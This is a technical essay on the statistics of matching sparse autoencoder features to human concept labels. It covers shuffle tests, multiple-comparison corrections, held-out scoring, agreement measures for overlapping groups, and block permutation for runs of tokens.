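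Rare features produce far more ties. With the label on 10 of 10,000 items, an unrelated feature that fires ten times and misses the label scores 0.495, because 99% of its shuffles tie. One that fires once and misses scores 0.4995. So the feature that fires once outscores the other in 99% of comparisons, although both are unrelated to the label. This has little effect on a search for the best feature, because these scores are far from the top. At the top, p-values correctly rank a feature that shares three items with the label above one that shares two, and both above one that fires once and happens to hit the label.

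The real-data evidence for p-values is modest. Klede and colleagues ran k-means on images of digits and faces, then used the adjusted Rand index and the p-value to select the clustering that best matched the true categories. Both selections had too many groups, but the one based on the p-value was slightly closer to the true number, a difference they describe as subtle.

Computing an exact p-value is intractable for large tables, and estimating it to within 0.001 by sampling can take 250,000 random tables per comparison. A faster alternative uses a normal approximation, whose p-values correlated at 0.998 or better with sampled p-values in tests. That correlation covers the whole range of p-values, so it is weak evidence of accuracy in the extreme tail, which is the part that matters when searching a dictionary of features. Single features need neither method, because the urn formula gives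 their exact p-values.

Each p-value applies to a single feature, so the significance threshold must account for the number of candidates. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the 16,384 candidates to give $3.1 \times 10^{-6}$. A match with three shared items passes this threshold, but one with only two doesn't.

### Shuffling the label and recording the best score

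Neuroscientists have the same problem when they test thousands of points in a brain scan. In a well-known 2009 demonstration, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner. A standard analysis without a correction for multiple tests found brain regions that appeared to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the effect in a language model with random weights. On 300 film-review sentences, many components of the model's internal activity individually correlate with sentiment at the 5% level.

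A standard remedy in brain imaging, which works equally well for a dictionary, is to repeat the whole search on shuffled data:

1. Score every feature against the real label and record the best score.
2. Shuffle the label across the items, leaving the features as they are.
3. Score every feature against the shuffled label and record the best score again.
4. Repeat the shuffle $B$ times and compare the real best score with the shuffled ones.

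The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles whose best score is at least the real one}}{B+1}$$

Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator of the p-value keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level for any number of shuffles. With $B$ shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so a p-value below 5% requires at least 20 shuffles.

In the 16,384-feature example, 48% of shuffles have a best overlap of at least two items, so a real best overlap of two has a p-value of about 0.48. A best overlap of three has a p-value of 0.0014, and getting a p-value that small requires at least 700 shuffles. The thousands of features tied at zero overlap don't affect the result, because only the best score in each shuffle counts. But ties at the top make the test conservative. No overlap lies between two and three, so a nominal 5% test has a false-positive rate of only 0.14%.

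Unlike the Bonferroni correction, this test also adapts to features that fire on the same items. If the 16,384 features were near-copies of only 1,000 distinct ones, an overlap of two would occur in 4% of shuffles and pass the 5% test, but Bonferroni would still require three. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) proves that, in the limit of many tests, no single-step method that controls the same error has more power than this one. The proof covers a broad class of problems where tests depend on one another in blocks and few effects are real. *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing* applies the method to conditional MI when selecting among many candidate sources.

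When features have different firing rates, chance matches by rare features can set a threshold that stronger matches fail to reach. If 1,000 features fire once each, at least one hits the shuffled label in 63% of shuffles. With the geometric mean as the normaliser, that feature's AMI is 0.24. A feature that shares three of its ten firings with the label scores only 0.19 and would fail the test, although a single feature would overlap that much by chance in only 1 in 11.6 million shuffles. Recording the smallest p-value in each shuffle instead of the largest AMI solves this, though *Permutation inference for the general linear model* warns that the discreteness of permutation p-values causes other difficulties. Another solution is to exclude features that fire so rarely that they couldn't pass the test even with a perfect overlap. This doesn't bias the result, because the exclusion depends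 on how often a feature fires and not on where it fires.

The shuffles take little compute because the features are sparse. Each item in the example activates about 16 features, so a shuffle requires counting only about 160 firings on the ten labelled items. For a label with 100,000 tokens and 100 active features per token, 1,000 shuffles require ten billion counts, which is still feasible.

Passing the test shows that a best match this strong would be unlikely under random shuffling. An untrained baseline could also pass, so the test can't establish that the match comes from anything the model learned.

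### Choosing on one half and scoring on the other

Shuffling tests whether the best score could be due to chance, but it doesn't correct the score, which is inflated even when the match is real. Suppose feature splitting has produced 20 features, each with ten firings that independently have a 50% chance of being on the concept. A feature with five firings on the concept has an AMI of 0.37. The best of the 20 will typically have eight, for an AMI of 0.70, so a researcher who reports that score will overstate how well any of the features tracks the concept.

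Held-out scoring removes this inflation. The researcher chooses the best feature on one half of the items and reports its AMI on the other half. If the items are tokens, each document should stay within one half, because neighbouring tokens share much of their context. Splitting one labelled dataset requires no new labels and only one pass through the dictionary, whereas Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, calls validation on different datasets expensive and often infeasible.

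Splitting the data leaves fewer labelled items in each half, which is a serious statistical limitation for rare labels. With five labelled items in each half, about 82 of the 16,384 unrelated features share one item with the label in the first half, and they all tie for the best score unless some feature shares two. The feature the researcher picks will almost certainly have no overlap with the label in the second half, so its AMI there will be about zero, which is correct for an unrelated feature.

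However, splitting the sample may cause a real feature to be missed. A feature that shares three items with the label in the full sample has two or more of them in the first half only half the time. Otherwise it ties with dozens of unrelated features or loses to them. The second half tests only one candidate, so a single shared item there has a p-value of about 0.5%. The feature leads in the first half and shares at least one item with the label in the second in 42% of splits, whereas the shuffle test on the full sample would always detect it.

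Repeating the split and averaging the scores gives a more stable estimate, but the selected feature may differ between splits. If it does, the average measures how well the selection procedure works rather than how well any one feature matches the concept.

### Searching for many labels at once

Testing several labels multiplies the number of comparisons again. Klotz and colleagues' bird photographs have 312 attributes, which would make 5.1 million pairs with 16,384 features. If every attribute applied to 10 of 10,000 items, there would be a 36% chance that at least one unrelated pair shared three items, which counted as strong evidence when testing a single label. *Mega-analysis methods in ENIGMA* likewise says that corrections in brain studies should cover the different measurements as well as the points in each image.

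The shuffle test can be extended to this case by recording the best score over all features and all labels in each shuffle. Each shuffle should move an item's labels together, so that attributes that tend to occur together still do. Using this maximum controls the chance of even one false match, and in the example it raises the requirement from three shared items to four.

A researcher who wants a list of matched concepts may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of matches on the list that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the 312 labels' p-values and finding the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $0.05k/312$. The $k$ labels with the smallest p-values count as matched. With 999 shuffles, no p-value can be below 0.001, so the procedure matches either no labels or at least seven. It needs at least 6,239 shuffles to be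 able to match just one label.

Enkhbayar instead controls the false discovery rate over features, with a method called knockoffs. It creates an artificial copy of each feature that has the same correlations with the other features but no information of its own about the label. A classifier then takes both versions as input, and a feature counts as a discovery if its weight exceeds its copy's by more than a cut-off. The cut-off is based on how often copies outweigh their originals by the same margin. The method selected 129 of 512 features on 4,096 sentences with positive or negative sentiment, at a target false discovery rate of 10%.

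The guarantee depends on modelling the features' distribution correctly, and Enkhbayar used a Gaussian model, which fits poorly when features are mostly zero. The method also needed more sentences than features, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 most active of the 32,768 features, which would discard most rare features before the test. The test doesn't support the conclusion that the 75% of the 512 that failed it carry no task-relevant signal, because a feature can also fail for lack of data or because another feature carries the same information.

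### Significance and size of effect

On millions of tokens, almost any real association is statistically significant, even a weak one. Suppose a feature and a label each cover 1% of ten million tokens and share 1,300 tokens, where 1,000 would be expected with no association. Their mutual information is then about 59 standard deviations above its mean under the permutation model, and the p-value is near $10^{-19}$, which remains significant after correction for 16,384 features. Yet the AMI is only 0.00007. The label applies to 1.3% of the tokens where the feature fires, compared with 1% of all tokens, so the feature is useless as a detector of the concept.

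Standardised scores, such as the 954 standard deviations that Li and colleagues reported, have the same problem because they grow with the sample size. Romano and colleagues argue for SMI with an example in which two clusterings each split 100 items into equal halves and agree on 94 of them. The AMI is 0.67, which Romano and colleagues consider modest for such close agreement, and the SMI is 64. With 10,000 items in the same proportions, the AMI would still be about 0.67, but the SMI would be about 6,600.

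A ranking by SMI or p-value can therefore put a common, barely related feature above a rare one that matches much better. The feature with 1,300 shared tokens has a far smaller p-value than the one that shares three of its ten firings with a label, but the rarer feature's AMI is more than 2,000 times higher. Significance is more useful as a filter. The shuffle test can exclude matches that chance could easily produce, and AMI on held-out items can then rank the remaining features.

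## Features that overlap

The scores in the previous sections evaluated one feature at a time. Using AMI to score a whole dictionary against a whole set of labels would require the dictionary to be a partition, with each token in exactly one group. But a token with 50 active features is in 50 groups, and a token with no active features is in none. Network researchers call such a set of groups a cover. Labels can form a cover too, since one bird photograph may have dozens of the 312 attributes that Klotz and colleagues used.

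A small example with eight words has two overlapping labels and three overlapping features:

| Word | Animal | Starts with S | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seal | yes | yes | fires | fires | |
| snake | yes | yes | fires | fires | fires |
| cat | yes | | fires | | |
| horse | yes | | fires | | |
| spoon | | yes | | | fires |
| stone | | yes | | | fires |
| table | | | | | |
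| lamp | | | | | |

Feature 1 fires on exactly the animals. No single feature matches "starts with S", but a word starts with S exactly when feature 2 or feature 3 fires. So the three features together identify both labels without error.

### Why the formula fails on a cover

Counting how often each feature coincides with each label gives a table that looks like a contingency table:

| | Animal | Starts with S |
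|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Feature 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Feature 3 | 1 | 3 |

The cells add up to 14, although there are only eight words. "Snake" adds 6 to the total, one for each combination of its three features and two labels, while "table" and "lamp" add nothing. Dividing the cells by 8 therefore doesn't give a probability distribution, which the MI formula requires.

Dividing by the actual total restores a probability distribution, but a perfect match can then score close to 0. Suppose we compare the two labels with themselves. The table has 4s on the diagonal and 2s elsewhere, because "seal" and "snake" have both labels. Its MI is 0.057 nats and both entropies are 0.693 nats, so normalised MI is only 0.08. *Generalization of Clustering Agreements and Distances for Overlapping Clusters and Network Communities* (Rabbany and Zaïane, 2014) explains that formulas based on this kind of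 table treat overlap as disagreement, so two identical covers score lower the more their groups overlap.

### Scoring every feature separately

A researcher can still use AMI by turning the dictionary into one or more partitions. Treating each feature as its own two-group partition keeps all the overlap. With the arithmetic mean as the normaliser, feature 1 has an AMI of 1 with "animal", while features 2 and 3 have AMIs of 0.23 and 0.50 with "starts with S". The best score for the S label is therefore 0.50, although the dictionary contains everything needed to identify it. Feature splitting makes it common in large dictionaries for several features to share a label. Scoring pairs one at a time can't measure how well those features identify the label together, unlike the many-to-one matching that Klotz and colleagues use.

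Redundant features cause the opposite error. If the dictionary had ten near-copies of feature 1, the average score over features would rise, even though the copies add no information. Averaging over labels instead, with only the best feature for each, avoids this double counting but does not solve the problem with split concepts.

### Keeping only the strongest feature

Assigning each item to its most active feature produces a true partition. Suppose feature 1 has the highest activation on "seal" and "snake". The groups are then the four animals, the pair "spoon" and "stone", and the pair that activates neither feature, so no group contains all the words that activate feature 2. Half the words in the animal group start with S, so the MI with the S label drops from its maximum of 0.693 nats to 0.347.

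When 50 features are active on each token, keeping only the strongest discards 98% of the firings. It also assumes that the strongest feature is the most relevant. A feature for the general type of text could be stronger than a part-of-speech feature on most tokens, and a comparison with part-of-speech labels would then mostly score the wrong features.

### Giving every set of active features its own group

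The remaining conversion groups two items together only if exactly the same features fire on both, so it loses no information about which features are active. In the example, it produces five groups: "seal", "snake", "cat" with "horse", "spoon" with "stone", and "table" with "lamp". These groups determine both labels, so the MI with "starts with S" reaches its maximum of 0.693 nats. But groups this small also have a high MI by chance, 0.396 nats on average, and their entropy of 1.56 nats raises the normaliser. As a result, the AMI is only 0.41 even though the code makes no errors.

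In a real dictionary the score falls to zero because nearly every token has a group of its own. There are about $10^{146}$ ways to choose 50 active features out of 16,384, so two tokens rarely activate exactly the same set unless the text repeats.

Suppose that all $N$ items are alone in their groups in partition $U$, and that $V$ is the partition given by the labels. Knowing an item's group identifies the item and therefore its label. No uncertainty about the label remains, so $H(V|U) = 0$ and

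$$I(U,V) = H(V) - H(V|U) = H(V)$$

Shuffling the labels gives items different labels but leaves every item alone in its group. The MI is therefore $H(V)$ in every shuffle, and so is the average. The formula for expected MI confirms this. With $a_i = 1$, a cell can only hold 0 or 1, and it holds 1 with probability $b_j/N$:

$$E[I] = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_j \frac{b_j}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\ln\frac{N}{b_j} = \sum_j \frac{b_j}{N}\ln\frac{N}{b_j} = H(V)$$

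The numerator of AMI is $H(V) - H(V) = 0$. If some items share a label, the score is therefore 0 with the geometric mean, arithmetic mean or maximum as the normaliser. With the minimum, the denominator is also 0, so the score is undefined. The first half of the argument is an old objection to raw MI. *Community detection algorithms* (2009) points out that splitting a partition's groups further produces a new partition whose MI with the original always equals the original's entropy.

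When every item is alone in its group, a fully informative dictionary and a random one both score 0, so the score doesn't show whether the features are informative. AMI can also be low when groups are small but contain more than one item. If a code sorts 1,000 items, half of them with the label, into 500 pairs that never mix labelled and unlabelled items, AMI is 0.11 with the arithmetic mean, 0.06 with the maximum, and 1 with the minimum. Clustering similar sets of features first, as Bolik and colleagues did, avoids the tiny groups but makes the score depend on the clustering method too.

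### Mutual information between covers

Other measures compare covers directly. The survey *Overlapping Community Detection in Networks* (2011) names the Omega index and a version of normalised MI for covers as the two most widely used.

Lancichinetti, Fortunato and Kertész introduced the first of these in *Detecting the overlapping and hierarchical community structure of complex networks* (2008). They treat every group as a yes-or-no variable and match it with the group in the other cover that leaves the least uncertainty about it. For covers $X$ and $Y$ with $K_X$ and $K_Y$ groups,

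$$H(X_k|Y) = \min_l H(X_k|Y_l)$$

$$\mathrm{NMI}_{LFK} = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{K_X}\sum_k \frac{H(X_k|Y)}{H(X_k)} + \frac{1}{K_Y}\sum_l \frac{H(Y_l|X)}{H(Y_l)}\right]$$

In the example, the best matches leave 0%, 62% and 42% of the uncertainty about the three features, and 0% and 45% of the uncertainty about the two labels. The averages are 35% and 23%, so the score is 0.71. On ordinary partitions, the measure is close but not identical to normalised MI.

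MI can't distinguish a group from its complement, so Lancichinetti and colleagues added a rule. Let $p_{11}$ be the share of items in both groups, $p_{00}$ the share in neither, and $p_{10}$ and $p_{01}$ the shares in only one of the two. They accept a match only if

$$p_{11}\ln\frac{1}{p_{11}} + p_{00}\ln\frac{1}{p_{00}} > p_{10}\ln\frac{1}{p_{10}} + p_{01}\ln\frac{1}{p_{01}}$$

If no candidate passes, the group counts as entirely unmatched. The condition excludes complements, but for rare features it also excludes good matches. Suppose a feature and a label each cover 100 of a million tokens and share 63. Their AMI is 0.53, but the left side of the condition is 0.000746 and the right side is 0.000755, so the pair counts as unmatched. With 64 shared tokens, it passes.

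McDaid, Greene and Hurley (2011), in *Normalized Mutual Information to evaluate overlapping community finding algorithms*, found a different problem. They split 200 nodes into 20 communities of ten and compared the full set with a subset of it. With only one of the 20 communities in the subset, $\mathrm{NMI}_{LFK}$ was still about 0.5, because that community had a perfect match and half of the formula therefore gave full marks. The same happens when one cover contains every possible group of items, since every group in the other cover then has a perfect match. Their version adds up the entropies before dividing:

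$$\mathrm{NMI}_{max} = \frac{\left(H(X) - R_X\right) + \left(H(Y) - R_Y\right)}{2\max(H(X), H(Y))}$$

Here $H(X)$ is the sum of the entropies of the individual groups in $X$, and $R_X$ is the sum of the $H(X_k|Y)$, the uncertainty about each group that remains after matching. $H(Y)$ and $R_Y$ are the same quantities for $Y$. This version rises linearly from near 0 to 1 as the subset grows from one community to 20. For the eight words, it gives 0.62.

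Neither version suits a dictionary that is much larger than the set of labels. Suppose 4,096 equally rare features include an exact match for each of 312 labels, and the other features are unrelated to the labels. $\mathrm{NMI}_{LFK}$ is 0.54 and $\mathrm{NMI}_{max}$ is 0.08, although the dictionary has found every labelled concept. Both scores count the other 3,784 features as errors, even though most of them may track concepts that nobody annotated. The part of the first formula that averages over labels is more useful by itself, because it shows that the features leave no uncertainty about the labels.

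Neither version corrects for chance, and both take the best match from thousands of candidates, so they have the selection bias of any search through a dictionary. Rabbany and Zaïane add that matching ignores everything outside the best pair. In their example, ordinary normalised MI scores the first of two non-overlapping clusterings higher, by 0.78 to 0.71, while the overlapping versions score the second higher, by 0.62 to 0.61 and by 0.61 to 0.53. *Comparing network covers using mutual information* (2012) extends MI in another way. Its score is 1 when a cover is compared with itself and lower when the groups differ in how they split, nest or overlap.

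### Counting the groups that two items share

The adjusted Rand index looks at pairs of items, and this idea carries over to covers more easily. Two items in a partition are either together or apart. In a cover, they can share any number of groups. The Omega index, which Linda Collins and Clyde Dent proposed in 1988, is based on the share of pairs for which both covers give exactly the same number. If $t_k^X$ is the share of pairs that have $k$ groups in common in cover $X$, then

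$$\Omega = \frac{o - e}{1 - e}, \qquad e = \sum_k t_k^X\, t_k^Y$$

where $o$ is the observed share of pairs with equal counts. In the example, 26 of the 28 pairs of words share as many features as labels. The exceptions are "seal" with "spoon" and "seal" with "stone", which share the S label but no feature. The expected agreement $e$ is 0.515, so the Omega index is 0.85.

Rabbany and Zaïane object that the index ignores partial agreement. If two items share two labels, a dictionary in which they share one feature gets no more credit than one in which they share none. This is a fundamental problem for autoencoders, because two related tokens may easily share 20 features and one label, which counts as a disagreement. Only pairs that share few features can agree, so we can learn little from the index about the most similar tokens.

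Their alternative uses the size of the difference. Let $C^X_{ij}$ be the number of groups that items $i$ and $j$ share in cover $X$. With all sums over pairs of different items, counted in both orders, their extension of the adjusted Rand index is

$$\mathrm{ARI}_\delta = 1 - \frac{\sum (C^X_{ij} - C^Y_{ij})^2}{\sum (C^X_{ij})^2 + \sum (C^Y_{ij})^2 - \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum C^X_{ij} \sum C^Y_{ij}}$$

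For the eight words, the squared differences add up to 4 and the denominator is 34.9, so the score is 0.89. For partitions, the score equals the ordinary adjusted Rand index, and for identical covers it is always 1.

The tests used artificial networks of 1,000 nodes, each belonging to at most two communities. Of the four algorithms that searched for the communities, MOSES found far more groups than the others. Both overlapping versions of normalised MI penalised it heavily, but the adjusted Omega index and the new index didn't. However, extra features still lower the new index. It would be about 0.14 for the dictionary with 312 exact matches among 4,096 features, if the features rarely overlap.

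Comparing all pairs is infeasible for millions of tokens. *A General Clustering Agreement Index* (Rabbany and Zaïane, 2017) shows how to calculate an approximate version from the overlaps between groups. For a given number of groups, the computation grows only in proportion to the number of items. This version also pairs each item with itself and estimates chance agreement from products of group sizes. It gives 0.90 on the example, but random reassignments of the words would average 0.12 instead of zero. The same paper defines an information-based index that reduces to normalised MI for partitions, so it has the chance bias that Vinh and colleagues designed AMI to remove.

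### Testing the measures for covers

Horta and Campello (2015), in *Comparing Hard and Overlapping Clusterings*, compared 34 measures, 24 of which accept overlapping groups. On data with a known overlapping structure, ten of those 24 failed to identify the correct clustering as the best, while another ten identified it and gave it the maximum score. Many of the measures generalise the adjusted Rand index, but Horta and Campello warn that its correction for chance doesn't carry over, because its derivation assumes a partition. In their tests on random clusterings, only their own measure, the adjusted grand index, had a constant average in every setting.

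The unadjusted grand index also counts shared groups. For items $i$ and $j$, $J_{ij}$ is the number of groups they share, and $S_{ij}$ is the number of ways to choose one group containing $i$ and a different group containing $j$. Their sum $T_{ij}$ is the number of groups containing $i$ multiplied by the number containing $j$. Then

$$\mathrm{GRI} = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\min(J^X_{ij}, J^Y_{ij}) + \sum_{i<j}\min(S^X_{ij}, S^Y_{ij})}{\max\left(\sum_{i<j}T^X_{ij},\ \sum_{i<j}T^Y_{ij}\right)}$$

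The adjusted version subtracts the expected value from the index and divides the result by 1 minus the expected value. Every item must belong to at least one group, so the example needs an extra group on each side for "table" and "lamp". The index is then 0.804, its expected value is 0.561, and the adjusted score is 0.55. This score is lower than the others mainly because "snake" activates three features but has only two labels.

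This sensitivity makes the measure unusable for most dictionaries. If every token has 50 active features and two labels, $T$ is 2,500 for the features and 4 for the labels. The index can't exceed 4/2,500, or 0.0016, however well the features match. Horta and Campello's experiment used random clusterings with at most 20 groups, so a mismatch this large could not arise. Their 34 measures also didn't include the Omega index or the overlapping versions of normalised MI.

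### Element-centric similarity and soft groups

Gates and colleagues, in *Element-centric clustering comparison unifies overlaps and hierarchy* (2017), proposed a measure that starts from the items instead of the groups. Imagine a walker that starts at item $i$. At each step, with probability $\alpha$, it picks one of its current item's groups at random and moves to a random member. Otherwise it returns to $i$. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of time it spends at $j$ in the long run. The similarity for item $i$ is

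$$S_i = 1 - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\sum_j \left|p^X_{ij} - p^Y_{ij}\right|$$

and the overall score is the average over all items. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and the same extra groups, the eight words score 0.93. The scores for individual words show where the covers differ. "Spoon" and "stone" have the lowest, at 0.87, because feature 3 connects them with "snake" but not with "seal".

The paper also shows problems with existing comparison measures, but its own formula does not correct for chance. A score of 0.93 is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline from the same data.

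All the calculations above treat a feature as either active or not, but measures for soft clusterings allow degrees of membership. *Adjusted Concordance Index* (2015) extends the adjusted Rand index to fuzzy partitions, in which each item divides a total membership of 1 among the groups. It argues that converting fuzzy partitions to hard ones loses information, because quite different fuzzy partitions can become the same hard partition. Binarising features loses information in the same way.

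But activations don't add up to 1, and dividing them by their total would change their meaning. A feature with the same activation on two tokens would seem weaker on the token where more features fire. Rabbany and Zaïane note that fuzzy measures don't apply when an item can belong fully to several groups, as "seal" does. Their 2017 index and Horta and Campello's index both allow memberships that don't add up to 1, so they suit autoencoders better, though they have other problems.

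| Measure | Score for the eight words | Averages zero when whole rows are shuffled | Main problem for dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping normalised MI (Lancichinetti and colleagues) | 0.71 | No | Rejects many good matches for rare labels |
| Overlapping normalised MI (McDaid and colleagues) | 0.62 | No | Same rule, and penalises features without labels |
| Omega index | 0.85 | Yes | Ignores partial agreement |
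| Extended adjusted Rand index (Rabbany and Zaïane, 2014) | 0.89 | Yes | Penalises features without labels |
| Adjusted grand index (Horta and Campello) | 0.55 | Yes | Near zero if active features far outnumber labels |
| Element-centric similarity | 0.93 | No | No baseline for chance |

### Shuffling whole rows

The permutation model extends to covers. The features form a matrix with one row per item and one column per feature, and the labels form a second matrix with the same rows. The model shuffles the rows of the feature matrix, keeping each row intact. After a shuffle, the features of "snake" might belong to "lamp", but they still fire together. Horta and Campello used this model for their correction. If each row has exactly one active feature, this model is the same as the ordinary permutation model.

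Shuffling all the features together breaks only the connection between features and labels. Every feature keeps its firing rate, and every pair of features fires together as often as before. The number of active features per item and the overlaps between labels also stay the same. Shuffling each feature separately would break up the co-firing too, so near-copies of a feature would count as independent chances to match.

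Row shuffling works with any score $S$ that has a known maximum. As in the shuffle test for the best-matching feature, a researcher recalculates $S$ after every shuffle, but here the average $\bar{S}$ serves as the expected score:

$$S_{adj} = \frac{S - \bar{S}}{S_{max} - \bar{S}}$$

A suitable score for a dictionary takes the highest MI that any feature has with each label and averages these values over the labels. Only features that overlap with the label more than expected by chance are eligible. The maximum score is the average entropy of the labels. Unlike most measures for covers, this score does not penalize features that match no label.

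For the eight words, the best MI is 0.693 nats for "animal" and 0.380 for "starts with S", with an average of 0.537. The example is small enough to find the expected score exactly. After a shuffle, each label covers a random four of the eight feature rows, and there are 70 ways to choose them:

| Best MI of any feature (nats) | Choices out of 70 |
|---|---|
| 0.693 | 1 |
| 0.380 | 5 |
| 0.216 | 13 |
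| 0.131 | 8 |
| 0.034 | 20 |
| 0 | 23 |

The average is 0.102 nats, so the adjusted score is $(0.537 - 0.102)/(0.693 - 0.102) = 0.74$. The expected MI of each feature alone is lower, between 0.080 and 0.092 nats, even though it also counts associations in the wrong direction. The difference is the selection bias from choosing among three features, which row shuffling includes automatically. Of the 2,520 distinct ways to match the two labels with the feature rows, only six score as high as the real one.

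The score is below 1 only because "starts with S" is split between two features. Suppose we also let the search combine two features into one that fires whenever either does. Features 2 and 3 together then match the S label perfectly, and the observed score rises to its maximum. The larger search also finds better matches by chance, so the expected score rises from 0.102 to 0.122 nats. The adjusted score is now 1, which is correct because the dictionary identifies both labels.

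For larger dictionaries, the average has to be estimated from random shuffles, because listing every shuffle is impossible. The error in this estimate is the standard deviation across shuffles divided by the square root of the number of shuffles. For one label in the example, the standard deviation is 0.13 nats, so 1,000 shuffles would give an error of about 0.004 nats. Searching combinations of features is a bigger obstacle, since 16,384 features form 134 million pairs. A classifier that predicts the label from all the features at once is more practical, as long as the researcher retrains it after every shuffle.

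Row shuffling still gives an adjusted score of zero when nearly every token has a unique set of active features, because the MI between those sets and the labels stays at the label entropy in every shuffle. It also relies on the same doubtful assumption as the permutation model, that consecutive tokens are interchangeable.

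## Other definitions of chance agreement

The permutation model assumes that unrelated groupings keep their group sizes and that any item can swap places with any other. Changing either assumption changes the average that AMI subtracts, and therefore what a score of zero means.

### Random groupings with other sizes

Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, compared the permutation model with two looser ones. The first fixes only the number of groups and treats every division of the items into that many groups as equally likely. The second does the same for all possible divisions, regardless of the number of groups. Both also have a one-sided version, in which the reference grouping is fixed and only the other is random. The permutation model gives the same average similarity whether one or both groupings are random.

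The choice of model for chance agreement can reverse the ranking of two features. Suppose a label covers 4 of 20 items. Feature A fires on one item, which doesn't have the label. Feature B fires on ten items, including all four with the label. The Rand index is the share of item pairs that are together in both groupings or apart in both.

| | Rand index | Adjusted, permutation model | Adjusted, one-sided with two groups |
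|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.61 | −0.07 | 0.21 |
| Feature B | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Feature A has the higher Rand index only because it leaves most items together, as the label does. Under the permutation model, a random feature that fires once would average 0.63 and one that fires ten times would average 0.49, so A scores below chance and B scores above it. Under the model that fixes only the number of groups, the expected index is 0.50 for both features, so A ranks first even though it is useless.

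Gates and Ahn found similar reversals in real data. They ran k-means 400 times on 1,797 images of handwritten digits, always with ten groups, and almost every run produced a different set of group sizes. Most runs changed rank when they replaced the permutation model with the one-sided model for a fixed number of groups, and the order of the top ten changed too. They also clustered tissue samples from 35 studies of gene activity in cancer. In seven studies the result was better than chance under the permutation model but worse than chance under the one-sided model, and in three the reverse was true.

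They recommend choosing the random model by what the clustering method holds fixed, and using a one-sided version when there is a reference. Human labels are a reference, so they clearly call for a one-sided comparison, but it is less clear what to hold fixed for the feature. A binarised feature always has two groups, but its firing rate is learned in training, so the advice, taken literally, would fix only the number of groups.

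That would be a mistake for sparse features. Almost every division of a million tokens into two groups puts between 49.8% and 50.2% of them in each, whereas a sparse feature might fire on one token in ten thousand. The upper bound on MI also becomes the logarithm of the number of groups, here 0.693 nats. A feature that perfectly matches a label on 100 of a million tokens has an MI of only 0.001 nats, so its adjusted score would be 0.0015. Keeping the firing rate fixed is much better. Gates and Ahn note that random groupings need not be equally likely, so another option is to draw firing rates from those of the actual dictionary.

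Fixing only the number of groups is easier to defend for the word clusters of Shani and colleagues, because k-means sets that number in advance and leaves the sizes open. But it works less well when categories are uneven. In the earlier example with categories of 30, 10, 6, 2 and 2 items, the one-sided AMI is 0.54 for the solution with five equal clusters and 0.48 for the one that recovers all three rare categories. AMI under the permutation model, with the arithmetic mean, ranks them in the opposite order. Even a perfect match would score only 0.67 under the one-sided model, because five uneven categories have an entropy below $\ln 5$.

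### Tokens that come in runs

The assumption that items can swap places freely is a bigger problem for text. A feature that responds to legal language may fire on most of a contract and then on nothing in the next hundred documents, and topic labels are clustered in the same way. Shuffling individual tokens breaks up these clusters, so the shuffled data contain far more independent evidence than the real data.

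An extreme case shows the size of the error. Suppose 100,000 tokens form 2,000 blocks of 50. Within a block, all tokens have the same label and the feature fires on all of them or none. The blocks are independent, and the feature is unrelated to the label.

MI depends only on the proportions in the contingency table, and repeating each block 50 times doesn't change them. The MI over 100,000 tokens is therefore the same as the MI over 2,000 blocks. By the chi-squared approximation, two unrelated yes-or-no groupings of $N$ independent items have an average MI of about $1/(2N)$, so the true chance average is

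$$\frac{1}{2 \times 2{,}000} = 0.00025 \text{ nats}$$

AMI assumes 100,000 independent items and subtracts about $1/200{,}000$, or 0.000005 nats, which is 50 times too little. The approximation fails for rare features, so the table uses exact averages where the rates are low:

| Rate of feature and label | True chance average (nats) | AMI subtracts (nats) | Ratio | Average AMI of unrelated features |
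|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00025 | 0.000005 | 50 | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 0.00018 | 0.000005 | 35 | 0.003 |
| 0.1% | 0.0000068 | 0.0000024 | 3 | 0.0006 |

The average scores remain tiny, so the bias hardly matters for a feature with an AMI of 0.4, but it affects significance tests much more. At a rate of 1%, the feature and the label each cover 20 blocks, and they share at least one block by chance 18% of the time. One shared block means 50 shared tokens. Under token shuffling, the expected overlap is 10 tokens, and the probability of an overlap as large as 50 is below $10^{-19}$. A search through thousands of features would therefore return hundreds of chance matches with extremely small p-values.

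Real runs are less rigid than these blocks. For common features and labels, a standard result from time-series statistics gives the factor by which runs inflate the chance average:

$$1 + 2\sum_{k \ge 1} r_f(k)\, r_c(k)$$

Here $r_f(k)$ is the correlation between the feature's values on tokens $k$ positions apart, and $r_c(k)$ is the same for the concept label. If both correlations are 0.9 for neighbouring tokens and shrink by a tenth with each further step, the factor is 9.5. Because the formula multiplies the two correlations, the factor doesn't increase if only the feature or only the label occurs in runs. It is therefore safe to compare a topic label with a feature that fires on scattered commas, but not with a feature that also fires in runs, as a topic does.

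### Keeping the runs intact

The most direct remedy is to shuffle larger units. The researcher leaves the feature's firings in place and gives each document the labels of another document, in their original order. This preserves the runs in both the firings and the labels while removing the connection between them. *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, the brain-imaging paper mentioned earlier, describes the same idea as exchanging whole blocks. Observations within a block may depend on one another as long as the blocks are exchangeable.

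In the example, shuffling whole blocks gives the correct average of 0.00018 nats at a rate of 1% and the correct p-value of 18% for a single shared block. The best-score shuffle test for a whole dictionary works the same way if each shuffle moves documents instead of tokens.

Documents differ in length, so their labels don't line up after a swap. One solution is to take a single passage of fixed length from each document. Using several passages from one document, or near-copies of the same web page, would bring back some of the dependence. The number of documents also limits the evidence. If a concept occurs in only three of 1,000 documents, its score is based on three observations, however many tokens those documents contain.

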